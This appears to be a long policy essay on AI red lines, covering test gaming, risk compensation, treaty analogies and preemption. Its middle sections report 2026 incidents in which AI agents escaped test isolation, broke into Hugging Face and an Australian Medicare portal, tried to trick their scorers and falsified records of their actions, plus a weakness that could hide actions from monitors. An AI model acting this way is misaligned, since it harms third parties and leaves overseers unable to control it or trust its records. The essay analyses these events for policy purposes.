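Cigarettes are a well-known example. In 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission began to measure their tar and nicotine with a machine that took a standard puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke reaching the machine. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers, and many took deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to. Average tar in the machine tests fell by roughly two-thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s, yet the US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that there was no convincing evidence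 that the design changes had an important health benefit. Meanwhile, some smokers, misled by the low numbers, had switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting. In 2009, Congress banned descriptions such as "light" and "low" without regulators' permission.

The comparison fits red lines that depend on a laboratory score. A developer could train a model that refuses the 500 questions about weapons in an official test but answers them when they are reworded. The comparison fits less well with the enforcement that Russell proposed, because a violation after release would also count. Cigarette companies would have gained little from the holes if they had lost the right to sell a brand whenever smokers inhaled more tar than the machine had recorded.

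In AI, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied whether companies could present ordinary improvements in ability as progress in safety. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. In every row below, a higher test score means a safer model.

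| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
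| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests in the study largely measured general ability. A company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the result as a safety achievement. But scores on the tests closest to red lines, on weapons and jailbreaks, were negatively correlated with general ability, so a company could not expect to pass those tests just by making its model more capable. The study supports the worry that companies can present general progress as safety progress, but it also gives some reason to think that this worry applies less to red lines.

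Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a test can be poor even when its correlation with ability is low or negative. The WMDP test uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, and a model might answer these incorrectly but still help someone who asked for practical instructions.

The researchers also found that a test's designers have little control over how companies use it. One bias test uses ambiguous questions that can reveal stereotypes and includes questions with clear answers for comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although those results mostly reflect ability. Similarly, a regulator could attach a careful caveat to a red-line certificate, and a company could leave it out of an advertisement.

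The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed. A developer can also leave a gap in its tests without gaming any of them, as OpenAI did before releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A developer that spends most of its testing budget on acts listed as red lines could easily leave a similar gap.

### What seat belts suggest about risk-taking

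Red lines might also make people more reckless. A hospital might give an AI system more control over treatment because it passed an official test, or a developer might release models faster. This would happen only if the people who control a risk notice the protection and gain something by being less careful.

The economist Sam Peltzman made an argument of this kind about cars in 1975. Engineering studies implied that US road deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety equipment. Peltzman's analysis suggested that more dangerous driving had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data indicated fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians.

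Later evidence on seat-belt laws has mostly been less pessimistic. In a 2003 study comparing US states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. In a 1988 go-kart experiment by Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller, people who wore a belt from the start drove no faster than people without one, but those who first drove unbelted and then put a belt on sped up more than those who had worn one throughout. Perhaps people respond more to a change in protection than to protection they have always had.

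Red lines could do net harm if the reassurance they give increased AI use enough to outweigh the failures they prevent. Suppose red lines prevent a share *r* of flagrant failures for a given amount of AI use, and reassurance increases use by a share *c*. Flagrant failures are then (1 − *r*)(1 + *c*) times their previous level, so the extra use cancels the benefit only if *c* reaches *r*/(1 − *r*). If red lines prevent half of these failures, for example, AI use would have to double.

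Harms outside the list get no such protection, so the people they affect are in the position of Peltzman's pedestrians. If these harms are proportional to use, they rise to 1 + c times their previous level. With r at 50% and c at 10%, flagrant failures fall by 45% while all other harm rises by 10%. Total harm increases only if more than about 82% of it was already outside the list. These figures are invented, but they show how premise 2 affects premise 3. The larger the share of harm that is gradual, diffuse or structural, the less recklessness it takes for red lines to do more harm than good.

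### The politics of "safety"

Another version of premise 3 concerns which questions reach the political agenda. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argues that the word "safety" steers policy toward audits, standards and reporting requirements. Chen thinks these measures don't address the constant surveillance and the loss of worker power that make AI profitable.

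His historical example comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described the right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this wording made violence by the authorities seem legitimate, and the aim of reform narrowed from ending violence to modernizing the police. Something similar could happen in a warehouse where AI tracks workers' every movement. Auditors could certify that the tracking was accurate and unbiased without anyone asking whether the company should track its workers so closely.

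Red lines avoid part of this criticism because they are prohibitions. A line against unauthorized surveillance forbids the practice regardless of how well a company carries it out. But a company can usually authorize the surveillance of its own workers, and none of the main lists limits an employer's power over pay or jobs.

Chen's analogy shows that a safety agenda can narrow reform, but not that this one has. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of a similar claim by critics, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The article offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment, which in turn increased concern about existential risk. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily reduce attention to present harms. However, it accepts that technology executives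 could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

Defenders of a joint agenda reply that the same institutions can handle both kinds of risk. An inspector with access to a model can test it for weapons advice and for racial bias. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that independent audits before release would reduce each of the four risks, including weapons and discrimination. Between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would do so. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the harms of existing AI may make a later catastrophe more likely, which would give both camps a reason to reduce those harms.

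This reply is convincing for bias but less so for power and work. Uuk and colleagues did not ask about effects on employment or the concentration of power, and Chen considers audits and reports too narrow. Incident reports record things that went wrong, so they may miss a company that replaces half its staff with AI as planned.

Experts, at least, are still concerned about the centralization of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose three main concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and the centralization of power came second with 23.5%. But Chen's claim is about what governments do with such concerns, which a survey of experts can't settle.

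### An experiment on red lines

The experiments on AI certificates measured trust but not support for other rules, and the climate experiments measured support for policies unrelated to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of news content, found that labeling information about a universal basic income as AI-generated did not change support for the policy. But the labels indicated where a text came from, not whether an AI system was safe.

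A direct test could randomly assign people to four groups. One group would read a short description of AI and its risks. The second would read the same description and learn that the government had begun to enforce five red lines. The third would also learn what the lines leave out, such as job losses and flattery. The fourth would instead learn that companies had adopted the five lines voluntarily. Everyone would then estimate the chance of several harms, some covered by the red lines and some not, and say whether they supported wider rules, such as audits of hiring software. Researchers could also give participants a task with a fallible AI assistant and record how often they checked its answers.

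If 60% of people would normally support the wider rules, detecting a five-point fall in support would require 1,536 people per group, by the rule of thumb from the insomnia example. Four groups would need 6,144 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers could repeat the test with legislators' staff, a small group whose views matter disproportionately.

False reassurance would lower the second group's estimates of harms that are *not* on the list, and crowding out would lower its support for wider rules. If both effects disappeared in the third group, regulators could largely fix the problem by publishing the limits of a list with every certificate. If they persisted, premise 3 would be much stronger. If neither appeared even in the second group, critics would have to rely mainly on evidence of what developers and institutions do.

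A survey cannot measure how developers respond, but a regulator could by keeping a second set of tests secret and comparing each model's scores on the secret and published tests. The two sets would cover the same dangers and be equally difficult. A model that did much better on the published tests would probably have been trained to pass them.

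## How much do red lines achieve by stopping flagrant failures?

Red lines would be counterproductive only if false reassurance did more damage than the lines prevent. If AI systems almost never committed the forbidden acts, even slight complacency could outweigh the benefit of the lines. But in 2026, several companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. The known damage was limited, so the case for preventing such acts also depends on how much harm a worse one could do.

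### The break-ins of 2026

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The company ran the test without many of its usual safeguards, but tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

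Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined about a week of this activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but most joined anyway. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

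The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be hacking something, but in June another OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on public spending on medicine. An Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, denied it access to some of the data, and the agent broke in. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

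Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic's July disclosure concerned three organizations. The evidence about Google is thinner. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report, mentions that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May.

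Nobody outside the companies knows how many such failures have occurred. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These figures count different things, and neither shows how serious a typical case was.

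Flagrant failures can be numerous even when they are extremely rare per task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If 80 of two billion runs had led to incidents, the rate would be one in 25 million. At that rate, a pre-release test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly find none.

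### Which red lines did the systems cross?

All of these break-ins violate the line "no breaking into computer systems" on the World Economic Forum's list. Whether they violate the other main lists is less clear. The Beijing line covers only cyberattacks that do serious damage, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to violating that line. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

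The Hugging Face agents also came close to the Beijing line on deception, which concerns misleading designers and regulators about whether a system would cross the other lines. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The falsification was meant to fool an automated scorer, so a regulator would have to decide whether it counts if the false records could also mislead a human investigator.

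Some of the agents' other misbehavior would not cross any plausible red line. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case, agents went beyond their instructions by finding freely available information at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online. OpenAI was worried enough to warn the federal agencies involved in this and similar incidents. But a rule against reposting public information would also forbid much useful work.

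Red lines that apply only to products, like those Russell proposed, also leave a gap. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that was never on the market, so a rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to it. A red line against break-ins therefore has to cover training and testing as well.

Released products are probably much safer than the systems in these tests. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own measurement, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some violations when people run an agent billions of times.

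### Should irreversible harm come first?

Defenders of red lines can argue that legislators should deal with irreversible harm before gradual harm. If a chatbot slowly makes people worse at judging their own conflicts, researchers can measure the damage and companies can change the chatbot. Nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. A government can also learn from its mistakes with gradual harm, but it can't use trial and error to find out which disasters are irreversible.

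The argument holds even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a society enjoys 100 units of well-being a year and will last another 100 years unless a disaster ends it. This year it faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would permanently destroy everything. It also faces a gradual harm that is certain to cause a loss of 2 units a year. The table shows each loss multiplied by its probability.

| Harm | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
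|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disaster | 1% | 10,000 units | 100 units |
| Gradual harm, corrected after 10 years | 100% | 20 units | 20 units |
| Gradual harm, never corrected | 100% | 200 units | 200 units |

If people correct the gradual harm after ten years, removing the 1% risk of disaster is worth five times as much as removing the gradual harm. But if nobody ever corrects the gradual harm, it is twice as bad as the risk of disaster. The two are equally bad if the gradual harm has about a 44% chance of becoming permanent.

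A longer future strengthens the case for preventing disaster only when the gradual harm is temporary. If the society would last 1,000 years, the expected loss from disaster rises to 1,000 units, while the loss from a gradual harm that ends after ten years stays at 20. If the gradual harm is permanent, the society would lose 2,000 units, still twice the expected loss from disaster. People who give great weight to future generations therefore have reason to worry about both kinds of permanent loss.

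The result also depends heavily on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the disaster's expected loss would be only 10 units, less than that of the temporary harm. A government should also compare how much harm its rules would prevent, rather than how large the problems are. With the numbers in the table, a red line that reduced the risk of disaster by a tenth would prevent 10 units of expected loss, the same as a rule that ended the gradual harm five years early.

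Gradual harm leaves time for correction only if people notice it and can still act. The insomnia example showed that a chatbot could injure a million people without a typical trial detecting it. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to correct, because the institutions people need to correct it would be getting less responsive.

Irreversibility also justifies only some of the red lines on a typical list. A court can order a company to retract a defamatory statement, and a user can learn that a supposed human was a chatbot. Even the damage from the 2026 break-ins was mostly reversible. Hugging Face and OpenAI lost control of some systems and credentials, but they could cut off access and repair the flaws. Australia's Medicare system itself remained intact.

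The case for an early rule against break-ins therefore rests on what more capable agents might do once they break in. They might copy themselves onto other computers, interfere with a hospital or resist a shutdown. Current and former OpenAI employees, quoted in the California Attorney General's complaint, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. These employees know the technology, but their warning is not a measured probability. Still, if a government waited for a break-in with irreversible effects before banning those with recoverable ones, the ban would come too late to prevent the irreversible harm.

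### Would proving compliance make AI safer in general?

Russell also hoped that having to prove compliance would make AI more controllable in general, which might reduce harms that aren't on any list of red lines. He and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum suggest that regulators could require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They also want safeguards such as continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown in case the argument is wrong.

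The best available evidence on this claim is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, although it was prompted by an embarrassing failure and not by a legal duty of proof. The company began building more isolated test environments and requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act, whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

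OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. It now rewards them for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken, and it is developing exercises that teach them to stay within their permissions and distrust unauthorized instructions. These changes address behavior that began long before the attack. During one training run that contributed to the model, more and more agents cheated by searching for hidden files or probing the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded this. In the first message on the improvised board, in May, an agent only asked whether others had found a missing file.

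A red line against break-ins would forbid only the last of these steps, but a developer that has to guarantee compliance would have a strong reason to stop the earlier ones too, even though none of them looked like a disaster. The attack's history is therefore good evidence for Russell's argument, because preventing a flagrant act required work on subtler misbehavior.

Some of this engineering could reduce harms that are not on any list of red lines. An agent that admits when a task is impossible is less likely to invent figures for an accountant or report a repair it never made. Training agents to respect permissions could also prevent small intrusions into private files that victims wouldn't notice. Like the break-in, these subtle harms come from an agent doing whatever completes its task.

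Flattery is a less certain case. OpenAI suspected that training on users' ratings had made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so flattery and cheating may both come from rewarding the wrong behavior. A company that got better at finding faulty rewards might fix both. But someone would first have to set up the monitor to detect flattery, because a system built to alert security staff when an agent steals a password won't flag a chatbot's praise for a bad business plan.

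Better control over individual systems would do little about structural harm. The pricing programs that kept prices high did what their owners wanted and stayed within their permissions. Reliable agents might even speed up the replacement of workers, since a company has more reason to hand its accounts to software that never exceeds its authority. The side-effect argument is therefore more convincing for harm from systems that disobey their users than for harm from systems that do what their users want.

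A red line against break-ins could also protect people who never use AI, though only from break-ins, not from flattery or unemployment. While testing its new defenses, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that widely used web software relies on. The flaw could have let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had released updated versions.

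OpenAI's improvements still fall well short of the guarantee that Russell wanted. Its test agents again escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet before the company fixed the weaknesses the agents had found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from monitors. Agents might still find such a route with more effort. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

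OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring could have achieved may also be optimistic. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring by studying that incident, so the system might do worse against an attack that looked different.

### What happened after the break-ins

Skeptics can reply that naming a red line has not stopped anyone from crossing it. Russell and his co-authors published the red line against break-ins in March 2025, more than a year before the attacks. When systems crossed it in 2026, no consequence followed automatically, and each company or government decided for itself how to respond.

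OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September, when another research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI chose when it began and ended. Condon reported that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This took time and engineering effort, but no outside body had to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

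OpenAI was slow to disclose the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, but the company did not notify Australia until September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company sent the notice to a mailbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

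Governments did respond to the breach. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the country's laws were adequate, and the breach gave its government another reason to propose AI safety legislation in 2027. In the United States, 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". In November, his advisers discussed standards for reporting incidents, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

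California went furthest, opening an investigation in September and suing OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the state wanted a court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. The state relied on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on a red line for AI. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

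These events are strong evidence that publishing a list of red lines does little by itself to restrain companies, but weak evidence about enforced red lines, because the lists were proposals that no regulator had adopted. Still, if companies cross red lines without penalty, the lines could become less credible over time, and the next violation might then seem normal.

The response also shows an advantage of rules against flagrant acts. California could name an attacker, a victim and the dates of the attack. It would be much harder to sue over a slight fall in millions of users' willingness to apologize. A flagrant failure gives officials something definite to investigate, even if no specific rule forbids it, and may bring political attention to weaknesses that had existed for months.

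But automatic penalties could make future violations harder to find. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records after the Hugging Face attack. A company that expected to lose its product over every violation would have less reason to search. Outside investigators cannot yet replace a company's own searches. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and examined a narrow period. Their agreement also let the company remove non-public information from their report, although they said they had noted anything important that was removed. To enforce a red line strictly, a regulator would need its own access to a company's records, and might need to offer lighter penalties to companies that report violations promptly.

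## Does it answer the objection to say that red lines are only a floor?

Even a regulator with full access to a company's records could enforce only the rules it has. Defenders of red lines reply that a list is only a floor and that they never meant it to be the only set of rules. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum wrote that red lines are "not intended to be exhaustive" and called them a starting point. The OECD blog article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls them a "crucial minimum baseline" but "not a complete solution for all AI risks". Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) takes a similar position on human rights, asking for enforceable red lines as the "minimum common denominator for accountability".

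The reply combines a logical claim with a political one. The logical claim is that leaving something off a list of prohibitions does not mean approving of it. The political claim is that governments will find it easier to agree on further rules once they have agreed on a minimum. The OECD blog article makes the political claim when it predicts that red lines would prepare the way for common standards, incident reporting and emergency plans.

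### What follows from leaving something off a list

Prohibiting some conduct does not imply approval of the rest. A law against drunk driving, for example, does not imply that driving after a night without sleep is acceptable. Other laws may cover what a list of red lines omits. Global Partners Digital points out that human rights law already requires governments and companies to restrict practices that they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. A surveillance system that was not on any list would still have to pass that test.

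However, an omission can have legal effects. When a law lists some things, judges sometimes infer that the legislature meant to exclude the rest. Drafters who want a floor should therefore write that their list is incomplete, as the signatories in Beijing did. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that courts cannot presume restrictions on states, so a state may generally do whatever no rule of international law forbids. Omitting a practice from a treaty on red lines would not mean approving it, but the practice would remain legal in many countries.

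The logical claim is a reply to critics who accuse defenders of promising complete safety, but not to premise 3, which is about how people react to a list. A sign that warns of thin ice at the north end of a pond makes no promise about the south end, but skaters could still crowd onto the south end because of the sign and fall through. The political claim is relevant to premise 3 because, if it is true, a list will lead people to ask for more rules, not fewer.

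### How much complacency could a floor offset?

Suppose a wide agreement on AI would prevent 100 units of harm a year, and governments have a 10% chance of reaching it in any given year. They would take ten years to reach it on average, and 1,000 units of preventable harm would occur in the meantime.

Now suppose governments first adopt red lines that prevent 30 of the 100 units of harm each year. If this makes them complacent and halves their yearly chance of reaching a wide agreement to 5%, the average wait becomes 20 years. At 70 units a year, the total harm is 1,400 units, so the red lines have made things worse. If the chance falls only to 8%, the total is 875 units. If it rises to 12%, as defenders would expect, the total is about 583.

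More generally, suppose red lines prevent a share *s* of the harm and change the yearly chance of a wide agreement from *p* to *q*. They reduce the expected total when:

s > 1 − q/p

By this measure, a floor that makes wider agreement more likely is always worth having. One that halves the chance of wider agreement is worth having only if the floor itself prevents more than half of the harm. The calculation treats all harm alike, so anyone who thinks preventing irreversible harm should come first would give red lines more credit.

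Nobody knows the value of *q/p* for AI. The experiments on climate policy showed that a partial measure can reduce support for a fuller one, but they measured opinions only once. Treaties provide evidence of what governments did over decades.

### Three treaties that began as partial measures

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of red lines for AI partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites these bans and other treaties as proof that hostile governments can cooperate. But the political claim also requires that a partial agreement lead to a fuller one.

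The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. At first, it required developed countries only to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three chemicals found in fire extinguishers. In 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They have since added many other chemicals to the treaty.

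The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 turned out differently. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried to negotiate a complete ban, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty committed them to keep negotiating, but they moved their tests underground instead. The United States conducted about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. American military leaders had demanded a vigorous program of underground tests in return for supporting the treaty, so the floor came with a promise to make full use of what it still allowed. Governments did not complete the text of a full ban until 1996, and that ban has still not entered into force.

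Public pressure also fell. The treaty ended most atmospheric tests, which had alarmed parents by leaving radioactive material in milk and children's teeth. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. Improved relations between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed too, as did the Vietnam War, which soon took up many activists' time.

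It is also unclear whether the treaty delayed a complete ban, since the three governments had failed to agree on one. Five years later they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which defenders of partial measures could count as further progress. Critics of red lines still have reason to worry about this case, because the most visible harm largely stopped, the public lost interest, and the arms race continued.

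The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Its prohibition is much wider than the lists, covering any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies need it, but using it in a bomb is illegal.

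In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was also missing from the lists. The criterion meant that the convention already prohibited the weapon, and the parties added Novichok agents to the most strictly controlled list the following year.

### What made a floor rise?

The treaties gave their parties very different means of making the rules stricter:

| Treaty | Scheduled review | Expert body | How the rules can become stricter |
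|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years | Panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics | A two-thirds vote can tighten limits on listed chemicals for every party; new chemicals need an amendment |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | None | None | An amendment needs the consent of all three original parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About every five years | Scientific Advisory Board | A simplified procedure can change the lists, and the general-purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals |

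The scheduled reviews mattered for the ozone layer because the science was changing quickly. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Strong evidence arrived within months, and governments had already agreed to reconsider the limits in 1990. In contrast, when a group of countries called a conference in 1991 to turn the Partial Test Ban Treaty into a complete ban, the United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could block it alone.

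Three treaties are not enough to prove that review clauses cause progress. Governments that already expect to tighten a treaty are more likely to include such clauses. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. AI companies have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

An agreement on AI would need reviews more often than every four or five years. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish rough safety commitments early and improve them repeatedly, much as they do with software. Critics should then pay less attention to a lack of rigor and more to how often a company revises its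 commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

Karnofsky's approach gives a good reason to adopt an imperfect floor quickly. But a company that can revise its commitments whenever it likes can also weaken them, whereas no party to the Montreal Protocol can loosen its own limits alone. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude from a workshop with 22 experts that AI needs institutions that can maintain and update risk estimates.

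The political claim also has to hold for new kinds of harm. Most of the chemicals added to the Montreal Protocol damaged the ozone layer, like the original ones. If an agreement on AI prohibited the listed acts "and any act of comparable severity", that clause could cover a new form of cyberattack, but it would not cover one more flattering reply or one more job lost to automation.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol did eventually extend it to a different kind of harm. In 2016, they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect ozone but warm the climate. These chemicals had largely replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, so the same companies, engineers and officials could deal with them. Similarly, an agency that tested AI models for cyberattacks might later test the same models for flattery. It would be much less suited to addressing unemployment, which depends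 on employers across the economy and falls under other ministries. The political claim is therefore more plausible for harms that a regulator can find by testing a model than for structural harm.

### How a floor becomes a ceiling

A floor leaves room for stricter rules only if no other rule forbids them. In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. Under floor preemption, states must meet the federal minimum but may go further. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and about 30 states require more. Ceiling preemption bars states from going further, so they generally cannot add their own safety requirements for the medical devices that federal regulators review most thoroughly.

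Suppose Congress required developers to show that their models will not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the law were only a floor, California could also require tests for flattery. If it preempted all state rules on AI safety, it would also be a ceiling, and its narrow list would be the most that any state could require. A law that preempted only state rules on weapons would still let California regulate flattery, so the effect of a ceiling depends on which rules it preempts.

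William Buzbee, a law professor, argued in 2007 that regulatory floors and ceilings are not mirror images. A floor lets states and courts respond if federal regulators make a mistake or fail to keep up with a changing risk, whereas a ceiling makes everyone depend on a single federal decision. His argument seems especially relevant to AI, where few people expect today's rules to suit the models of five years from now.

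Companies reply that they cannot easily comply with dozens of different laws. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of rules, with 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures that year. If every state set its own limit on flattery, a developer might have to offer several versions of the same chatbot. A strict national rule could also protect more people than strict rules in a few states and none elsewhere. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on how good the national rule is.

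An early proposal, made by Republicans in Congress in 2025, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any national rule. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objected because states would be unable to act and there would be "no national policy as a backstop". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot override state laws by order alone.

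Other proposals combine a floor with a ceiling. In October 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* suggested a federal floor, mainly about safety, that would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they evaluate and reduce safety risks. In exchange, a ceiling would stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, including laws on algorithmic pricing, one of the best-studied structural harms. The proposal relies on ordinary lawsuits to compensate people for actual harm, but these would rarely help victims of diffuse harm, as the insomnia example showed.

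Even a voluntary commitment can become a ceiling. OpenAI's letter asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under this proposal, California could still have passed stricter rules, but a developer that had signed either document would not have had to follow them.

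OpenAI published a fuller framework for national regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who should assess the models. If Congress enacted the most detailed parts first, it would restrict state rules before setting a federal floor.

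The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported in November 2026 that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could lead to new efforts to pass AI safety rules and a clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions. The outcome of this dispute could also affect general state laws such as those California used to sue OpenAI. A federal statute that preempted only AI-specific laws would probably still allow such suits, but a broader one might not.

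### Can the agreements of late 2026 grow?

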